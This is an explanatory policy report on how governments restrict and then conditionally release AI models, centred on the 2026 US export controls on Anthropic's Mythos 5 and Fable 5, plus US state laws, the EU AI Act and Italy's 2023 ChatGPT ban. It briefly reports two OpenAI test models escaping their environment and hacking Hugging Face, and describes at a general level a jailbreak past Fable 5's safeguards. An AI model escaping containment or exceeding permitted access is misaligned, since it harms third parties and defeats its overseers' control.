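# Conditions governments attach to lifting restrictions on AI models

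## How AI models are restricted, and the general laws that also bind their developers

Conditional relief is the lifting or easing of a government restriction on an AI model in return for duties its developer accepts. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the American company Anthropic. It withdrew the controls 18 days later, after Anthropic agreed to detect security risks, work with the government on releases and report malicious activity. Other governments have cut off AI services and restored them under their own conditions.

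California, New York and the European Union have passed general laws that impose overlapping duties on every developer of sufficiently powerful models, including developers that no government has restricted. A company that negotiates the end of a restriction must still comply with any of these laws that cover it. It can therefore have similar duties to several authorities at once, with different definitions and deadlines.

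### Forms of restriction

A licence requirement obliges a company to get government permission before it exports or shares a given item. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department body that runs export controls, can impose one through public regulations or by sending a single company an "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs an export licence. US law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so an export rule can prevent a developer's own foreign engineers from accessing its model.

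In its June order, BIS told Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. According to *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic could not reliably screen its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

Data-protection authorities can also order a company to stop processing personal data. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so such an order can take the service offline in that country, even if the authority is concerned only with privacy and not with the model itself. This happened with ChatGPT in Italy in 2023.

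A government can also block a service, usually by telling internet providers to cut off access to it. Blocking needs no cooperation from the developer, but users can get around it by routing their traffic through another country, and it does not affect the model's availability elsewhere.

Finally, officials can ask a company to delay or narrow a release. OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners, which are organisations allowed to use a restricted model before, or instead of, the general public. It reportedly did so at the US government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A request has no legal force, so the company has no order to challenge. A request probably carries more weight when the same government has just used a binding order against a competitor, as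 the US government had about two weeks earlier.

### Forms of relief

Forms of relief differ mainly in how much of the restriction remains. Full withdrawal ends the restriction. Any promise the developer made in exchange must then hold without it, and the government's most obvious way to enforce that promise is to threaten to reimpose the restriction. An exemption for named users keeps the ban for everyone else, and the government decides who is on the list. Under a licence with conditions, the developer still needs permission, but may act within the licence's terms and can lose the licence by breaking them. Conditional unblocking is the equivalent for a blocked service. Users regain access, but the authority reserves the right to block the service again.

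One case can pass through several of these. Chatham House reports that on 26 June the US government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a select group of American companies and agencies, which was an exemption for named users. On 30 June the government fully withdrew the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5, which Anthropic describes as having the stronger safeguards, returned to the public worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which further organisations would get Mythos 5.

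### The three duties

To detect misuse, developers watch for people who try to do harm with a model and for weaknesses that would let them. Among other things, they look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. They commonly use a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful.

Pre-release consultation means giving a government access to a model, or information about it, before release, whether or not the government can block the release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, already examines unreleased models under agreements with the major developers. An executive order of 2 June 2026 also asked companies to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of testing before general release.

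Reporting incidents means telling an authority about something that has already happened, but the types of incident covered differ. Anthropic promised to report malicious activity, which concerns what people do with a model. California's law requires reports of "critical safety incidents" and the EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", each of which has its own legal definition. If a developer catches a criminal group using its model to write fraudulent emails, that is malicious activity in the ordinary sense, but it falls far below the level of harm in California's definition.

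### Duties by agreement and duties by statute

The terms that Anthropic accepted bind only Anthropic, so a competitor with an equally capable model has no obligations to the Commerce Department under them. Other affected companies had no formal chance to comment on the terms. When a legislature passes a statute, it fixes the threshold and the wording in advance, and every developer above the threshold has to comply. A developer can often work out before training a model whether the law will apply.

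Hoefer contrasts rules that an agency makes through public notice and comment with policy that builds up through one-off actions. The worry is that each action becomes a precedent, and that the precedents start to function as a rule before anyone has written one.

When the June order was issued, there was also no published test for when to restrict a model. Hoefer sets out two candidates. Under an incremental-risk test, officials would ask whether a model lets an adversary do materially more than other available models already allow, which would keep restrictions rare. Under a capability-based test, a sensitive capability would be enough to justify a restriction, however common it had become, and nearly every leading model has some capability that officials could call sensitive. A serious argument for the capability-based test is that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread.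 Hoefer also expects agencies to drift towards it for the weaker reason that it is easier to administer, because an incremental-risk judgement requires current knowledge of what everyone else's models can do.

A general law gives developers more certainty than a letter from the Commerce Department, but it can miss serious events that legislators did not foresee. A government can respond to such events by acting against one company. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. None of this triggered a duty under California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the event itself. In August, with only days left in the legislative session, it asked California to extend the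 law to models still in training or evaluation.

### Whom the general laws cover

The American laws and the EU AI Act all treat the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations, as a proxy for its capability. The table outlines their scope.

| Law | Models | Developers | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | All developers of such models; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since 1 January 2026; some provisions start 1 January 2027 |
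| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations, with a link to New York | Same revenue line as California | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10²³ operations as an indicator, plus a wide range of tasks | Providers of any size | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or by Commission decision | Providers of any size | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

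### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The act, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general outputs and many possible uses) trained using more than 10²⁶ operations.

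The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A developer that spends 7 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and another 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, though neither stage alone would have reached the threshold.

It is less clear whether the law covers a company that lightly fine-tunes another company's very large model. The count of computing power includes the original training run, which might suggest that it does, but the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies should be subject to such policies as one of the choices California faces in implementing the law.

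SB 53 divides developers into two tiers. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started to, is a frontier developer and must make basic disclosures and report incidents. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, including the duty to publish a safety framework and follow it.

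The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

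Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This matters for consultation with governments because giving an unreleased model to an outside tester does not trigger the disclosures that California requires at deployment.

The thresholds in California's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer may change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, taking into account federal and international thresholds and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Any change would need new legislation.

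### New York's RAISE Act

Older summaries of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act can mislead because New York rewrote it after enactment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 and a replacement text on 27 March 2026. The rewrite adopted California's computing and revenue thresholds, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rewritten Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the codified text at Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) still gave that date in November.

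The amended law applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate "in whole or in part" in New York State, including models from developers based elsewhere. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts only Empire AI, a research consortium in the state, and accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research on AI.

New York also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers information such as ownership and contact points, and developers must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information materially changes. This requirement is much weaker than licensing each model, because the filing does not require an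 official to judge whether a model is safe. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the statements and can add reporting requirements by regulation.

A developer's promise to the federal government to report malicious activity probably doesn't change its duty to report incidents under these state laws, unless a state decides otherwise. New York's duties expressly apply in addition to those under other laws. Both states let a developer meet the incident-reporting rules by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document, once the responsible state office has designated it as equivalent or stricter. But a letter to one company doesn't easily fit any of those categories.

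Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the act's requirement of a yearly independent audit, which neither of the other two states has. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate them in all three.

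### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's coverage starts with much smaller models. It applies to general-purpose AI models, which the Commission's guidelines identify mainly by three indicators: training that used at least 10²³ operations, the ability to generate language, images or video, and competence at a wide range of tasks. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a model below that training threshold can still qualify and one above it can fall outside, depending on how general it is.

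The heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk. Article 51 of the Act, in the wording at activeMind.legal, presumes that a model has the necessary "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts, and it can amend the thresholds without a new act of parliament. The presumption starts at a tenth of the American figure, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under it but not under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

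European duties can also begin earlier in a model's life. Recital 112 of the Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires a provider to notify the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Since developers allocate computing power well in advance, a provider can learn this before training is over.

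These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, demand access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce risks and impose fines. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act therefore sets out in advance both the duties and the power to restrict a model. The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and uses its formal powers where those are not enough, so some bargaining is likely under a general law too.

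The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, did not postpone these powers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement against general-purpose models began on 2 August as planned. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the amendment expanded the AI Office's role by giving it exclusive oversight of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. A chatbot that runs on its maker's own model is one example.

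The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with duties that bind them whether or not they sign. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Signatories can point to the Code when the AI Office asks how they comply, but other providers have to show compliance in other ways. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

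Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI is listed separately because it signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta, which declined to sign in 2025, is not listed, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

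## The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the terms on which it was lifted

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, particularly hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

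The split reflected how good the underlying model is at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fortune (2026) reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the test ranges that the UK government's AI Security Institute uses to measure hacking ability.

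The safety of the public release therefore depended on Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch. The US government, the UK institute and private testers helped the company try to break them for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks can beat every safeguard in the industry, and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

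### The Amazon report

Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

Soon afterwards, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy reportedly met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials. The officials decided to cut off access and President Trump approved the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

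Accounts of the next few hours differ. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, said the government told the company about the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a Politico account of tense calls between Amodei and several senior officials, one of whom called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

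Anthropic mentioned no such request in its statement that evening. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and that it believed the order was a misunderstanding. Both accounts could be true, since a company that considers a finding trivial may well decline a phone request to withdraw a product, and officials who consider the finding serious would take that as a refusal. A commentary in Lawfare argued that formal assessments of new models and their safeguards would work better than phone calls from Amazon's chief executive.

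### The letter of 12 June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane (*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026). The US government does not publish is-informed letters like this one, as Just Security notes, so the public knows the wording of Lutnick's letters to Anthropic mainly from journalists and lawyers who have quoted them.

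Bloomberg saw a copy of the first letter, and its report appears in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". Lutnick expressly included deemed exports, set no end date and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

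A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order left American customers inside the United States free to use both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time. Checking users' locations would not have been enough, because a French student in Boston is also a foreign person. Any answer Fable 5 gave to an unverified user could have been an unlicensed export, which carries criminal penalties. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night and left its other models running.

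Peter Swire, a Georgia Institute of Technology professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Scientific American that officials used export controls but "their real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included". Sacks's account gives this some support. If officials first asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or pull it, that request would already have affected American users.

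The legal reason Lutnick gave in the letter was an unacceptable risk that the military intelligence services of China, Russia or certain other countries would get hold of the models and use them. He did not set out the facts behind that judgement. The jailbreak became known as the trigger through Anthropic's statement and Sacks's comments, so the reason discussed in public differed from the one in the letter from the start.

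### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic's main evidence was a comparison with other models. It gave less capable models the tasks from Amazon's report and found that many of them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic said on 12 June that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known.

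If that is right, the order did little to keep these results from a foreign intelligence service, which could have got them from a Chinese model. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers demonstrated, not what a more persistent attacker might have extracted from Fable 5 with the same method or a better one.

Outside experts mostly agreed with Anthropic. On 14 June more than 80 security executives and specialists, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the restrictions. Like Anthropic, they argued that other models could replicate the capability, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

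Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that Fable 5 could not search the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, for security bugs. He thought only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read the Amazon report, considered the capabilities shown potentially useful to attackers but vital to defenders. She did not consider this a bypass of the guardrails.

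The government published no technical case, so Sacks's remarks are the fullest statement of its view. He argued that Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation, and he found it hard to understand how the company could then say that a jailbreak "allowing operability of a cyber weapon" was not serious (quoted in New Kerala, 2026).

A reasonable argument supports that complaint. Fable 5 is the Mythos model with safeguards, so any hole in them could give users access to Mythos's capabilities. On this view, officials should care more about how quickly Amazon's researchers got through the safeguards than about the handful of bugs they found. Anthropic itself warned that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak one day, which makes the worry harder to dismiss.

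The dispute therefore depends largely on how much a narrow jailbreak reveals about the chance of a broad one. Anthropic thinks it reveals little. It had set Fable 5's safeguards to block many harmless requests as a margin of safety, and it says Amazon's researchers got into that margin but did not reach the dangerous capabilities. In Hoefer's terms, this is also an argument from incremental risk, while Sacks was arguing from the capability of the underlying model.

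Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Only Anthropic has reported this. If CAISI thought so of the original safeguards, the department's own specialists had a much better opinion of them than the order implied.

The fear of diversion is harder to assess, because it concerns who gets the model as well as what it will do. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials had worried about Anthropic giving Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Diversion through such a partner is a more direct route to a foreign intelligence service than a jailbreak of Fable 5. But officials could have dealt with this small group of partners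 individually, so the concern does little to explain a ban on every foreign user of both models.

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also wrote to Lutnick, in a letter published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), to request the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding. They asked whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard, what criteria it would use to lift the order, and who would decide. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

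Some observers suspected a motive unrelated to the jailbreak. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the order. He still found the facts too unclear to determine the motive. The quick settlement is some evidence against revenge, since a government that mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic could have kept the order in place longer.

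### Partial relief on 26 June

Talks began at once. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and within days the two sides were drafting a joint framework for judging security risks and deciding when the government should intervene, according to a Politico report cited by the Miami Herald. GMT8 Press' *Anthropic promises to deepen its cooperation with the White House* (2026) reports that by 18 June Anthropic had sent Lutnick a proposal promising closer cooperation and faster work on security problems. This is a weak source, but if it is right, Anthropic helped to draft the terms it later accepted.

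Lutnick's second letter came on 26 June. He addressed it to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, although the first had gone to Amodei. Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were now in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to the organisations listed in an annex or to their foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 organisations, all American, including major companies and government agencies.

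All other restrictions stayed in place. Lutnick could change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports, and he granted no exemption for Fable 5. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. That makes sense if officials were mainly trying to control who had access, since they could check a list of 100 organisations but not the public.

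The exemption let Anthropic's own foreign employees work with Mythos 5 again, which mattered because some of them might be needed to fix the safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) confirms that the exemption did not cover Fable 5. Read literally, the rules now let a foreign engineer at Anthropic use the more dangerous model but still required a licence for the safer one.

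Sam Altman, the chief executive of rival developer OpenAI, criticized the selection of users by name. OpenAI had just accepted a similar limit on GPT-5.6. Altman said that extensive safety testing was reasonable but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". European officials and other allies complained to Semafor about their new dependence on decisions made in Washington.

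The 26 June letter also contained an early version of the later bargain. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government "on protocols and standards and releases for the Covered Models", but he gave no details.

### Withdrawal on 30 June

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he explained in a post on X that BIS had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by them. He added that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is striking because the executive order of 2 June had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

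The public still does not know exactly what persuaded the department to lift the order. The main technical change was a new safety classifier that, in more than 99% of cases, blocks the jailbreak technique Amazon reported. It also blocks more harmless coding requests. Neither Anthropic nor Lutnick announced any new check on users' nationality, even though the original order was based on nationality. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

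Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Access for further Glasswing partners still depended on talks with the government, so in practice officials kept a say over who could use the model after they gave up legal control.

### What Anthropic agreed to

In one sentence of his 30 June letter, Lutnick listed three commitments Anthropic had made. Reuters quoted that sentence in full in a report The Jerusalem Post published as *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*.

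Anthropic must first "proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models". "Proactively" presumably means that Anthropic should look for problems itself rather than wait for another company to report them. The requirement to "address" risks responds to Sacks's complaint that Anthropic would not fix the flaw. But Lutnick did not define a security risk or set a deadline for dealing with one. It is therefore unclear whether a jailbreak that yields only harmless results counts, which the two sides had been arguing about since 12 June.

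Anthropic's commitment on releases is to "work diligently" with the government on protocols, standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models". The equivalent promise on 26 June covered only the "Covered Models", so in four days its scope grew from two existing products to any model Anthropic might build. The commitment has no capability threshold like those in California's law or the EU's, so read literally, it includes even a small, cheap model that could not threaten anyone.

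It is also unclear what working with the government on a release involves. Anthropic could meet the literal terms by showing officials a model and listening to their concerns, but officials might expect it to wait for their agreement. Lutnick did not write that Anthropic needs approval for future releases, or that it may release a model over an objection.

Finally, Anthropic must inform the government of "any malicious activity". This is the broadest of the three on its face, because it has no minimum level of harm and is not expressly limited to Mythos and Fable. Lutnick did not name an agency to receive the reports or say how quickly Anthropic must send them. Anthropic has so many users that a literal reading would cover a vast amount of petty fraud, which officials would not want reported to them.

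None of the commitments has an end date. Spencer Fane points out that the specific terms remain undisclosed, and that the letter sets no criteria for bringing the controls back and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Customers who lost access for 18 days got no protection against a repeat. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to keep "its commitments". The vagueness is therefore a bigger problem for Anthropic than for the government, because the company has to guess what would count as a failure.

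Lutnick has since publicly assessed Anthropic's compliance once, at a G20 meeting on 2 September. He said "They've done what we asked" and added that the administration now trusted Anthropic, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). His reported remarks don't specify which acts satisfied him.

### The company's own version

On the day of the withdrawal, Anthropic published four commitments of its own. It described them as a mix of new proposals and existing work with the government, which it said went back nearly two years, and did not present them as the terms of the letter. Some of these apparent conditions for lifting the order may therefore be work Anthropic was already doing.

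The table matches the two sets by subject. Anthropic's promise on information sharing appears twice because it covers parts of two of the government's terms.

| Subject | Government's term in the 30 June letter | Anthropic's published commitment | Whose term is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in the models | Proactively detect and address security risks | Quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and share new safeguards for independent testing | The government's, with detail added by Anthropic |
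| Releases | Work diligently on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models | Give early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards | The government's, with a narrower version from Anthropic |
| Malicious activity | Inform the government of any malicious activity | Notify officials of significant misuse patterns and share threat intelligence before publishing it | The government's, with a narrower version from Anthropic |
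| Joint research | None | Provide dedicated teams, computing power and expertise | Anthropic's own |
| Industry standard | None for other companies; "standards" for Anthropic's models only | Work towards a shared, voluntary standard for all frontier developers | Anthropic's own |

Anthropic's wording is more precise than Lutnick's and narrower on two points. Anthropic promised to report significant misuse patterns, whereas Lutnick wrote "any malicious activity". It promised early access only to models that push the frontier forward in areas relevant to national security, whereas Lutnick wrote "future models".

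If Anthropic released a new model with no unusual hacking ability without first showing it to officials, it would keep its published promise on early access, but Lutnick could say that it had failed to work with the government on the release. Anthropic might reply that its post explains how both sides understood the letter, but no public document confirms that the government accepted that explanation. Anthropic would be safer assuming that Lutnick's wording prevails, because he decides whether to reimpose the controls.

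### Joint research and computing power

Anthropic said it was "substantially scaling up" joint work with government partners on AI security. It said it would set up dedicated teams for priorities it shares with the government, and make its experts in safety and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) available to improve methods for evaluating AI. It also promised "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Nothing in the part of the letter that Reuters quoted corresponds to these research commitments.

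Computing power could be the most useful of these. Testing a frontier model thoroughly is expensive because it means running the model a great many times, often on long tasks. An agency with a limited budget can run more tests if the developer pays for the computing.

Anthropic did not say how much computing power it would provide or for how long, and it gave no figures for staff, so its promise is hard to check. An agency that relies on a developer's computers and experts to test its models is also less independent of that developer. This matters less if the agency can also test on its own hardware, or if several developers contribute.

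Since Lutnick didn't list joint research among the three terms, Anthropic could probably scale it back without breaching the deal. But his reservation refers only to "its commitments", and Anthropic used that word for all four of its promises, so a government looking for a reason to act could argue that the research promise counts too.

### A common industry standard

Anthropic's fourth commitment was to work with the government and other developers towards what it called "a common industry bar", a voluntary standard for the security and evaluation of frontier models. Anthropic offered to contribute evaluations, software tools and best practices that the government could apply to every developer.

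In a related project, Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a common way to score how severe a jailbreak is and decide how developers should respond. The project was meant to address the cause of the June dispute, in which Anthropic, Amazon and the government had all looked at the same report but had no agreed scale for rating it. Amazon's participation is useful because a scale designed by Anthropic alone would look like an attempt to excuse jailbreaks of its own models.

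Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a common standard. For now, it alone has to meet Lutnick's terms, and a standard that applied to its competitors would remove much of that disadvantage. It would also give officials a basis for treating similar models alike, which the four members of Congress had asked about.

A voluntary standard has limited reach because developers that dislike it can decline to join. Anthropic implicitly acknowledged this when it said that the rules should eventually become "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers. On the night of the shutdown, it had similarly said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

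## Conditions set by other governments for unblocking AI services

Governments were already attaching conditions to lifting AI restrictions three years before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. In spring 2023, Italy's data-protection authority stopped ChatGPT from operating there, then let it return four weeks later under a published list of conditions. South Korea's privacy regulator reached a looser settlement with the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025. In early 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked and then restored Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

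### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, opened an inquiry after reading about the bug in the press and soon had wider concerns. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), OpenAI had not properly told people that it trained its models on their data, had no evident legal basis for that training, and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT also sometimes gave false information about real people.

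The Garante's president issued an urgent order on 30 March under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, lets national authorities temporarily limit a company's use of personal data. OpenAI then blocked Italian users itself, according to the legal newsletter IRIS Merlin (2023).

OpenAI offered a meeting on 3 April, and its executives spoke to the Garante's commissioners by video on 5 April. By 7 April the company had asked the Garante to lift the order. On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions, which it published in full in Italian and English as *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2023).

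| Condition | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Explain publicly how it trains on personal data, including data about non-users | 30 April | Published a new privacy policy and help pages |
| Let people object to training on data obtained from third parties | 30 April | Added an online form for Europeans |
| Let people correct false information about themselves, or delete it if correction is impossible | 30 April | Took requests by form or email, and kept researching correction |
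| Show the privacy notice before sign-up, and to existing users when they return | 30 April | Added links and a pop-up window |
| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April | Cited its "legitimate interest" instead |
| Let users object to training on their own data | 30 April | Added an opt-out form |
| Ask users their age and exclude minors | 30 April | Excluded under-13s, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm parental consent |
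| Submit a plan for verifying ages | 31 May, with use from 30 September | Proposed several methods, then chose an outside company, Yoti |
| Run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Gave a newspaper interview, bought advertisements in two papers, made a web page and proposed a video |

OpenAI had to meet the first seven conditions before ChatGPT could return. It reported on 28 April that it had done so, and the Garante announced the restoration the same day, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. That left little time for a formal check, but most of these measures were forms and notices on a public website, so officials could see whether they existed.

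The Garante had asked for an age gate that excluded minors, but OpenAI let in teenagers who confirmed that a parent had agreed. The Garante still allowed the service to resume, and later counted the age gate in OpenAI's favour when it calculated a fine.

The information campaign caused far more trouble. OpenAI reported on 15 May that it had complied, but it had not first agreed the content with the Garante, which objected three days later and asked for a new plan. OpenAI offered to arrange messages on national television and radio, but in June the Garante judged these unlikely to reach enough people. The Garante also refused to let OpenAI use its logo.

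In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, including €5.68 million for failing to carry out the campaign as ordered. The rest was for breaches of the GDPR itself, mostly over transparency, the legal basis for training and age checks. OpenAI argued that it had been given little more than a month, had few staff with the right experience and had at worst misread the order. The Garante replied that the breach was serious because ChatGPT's return had depended on OpenAI following that order. It also ordered a new six-month campaign.

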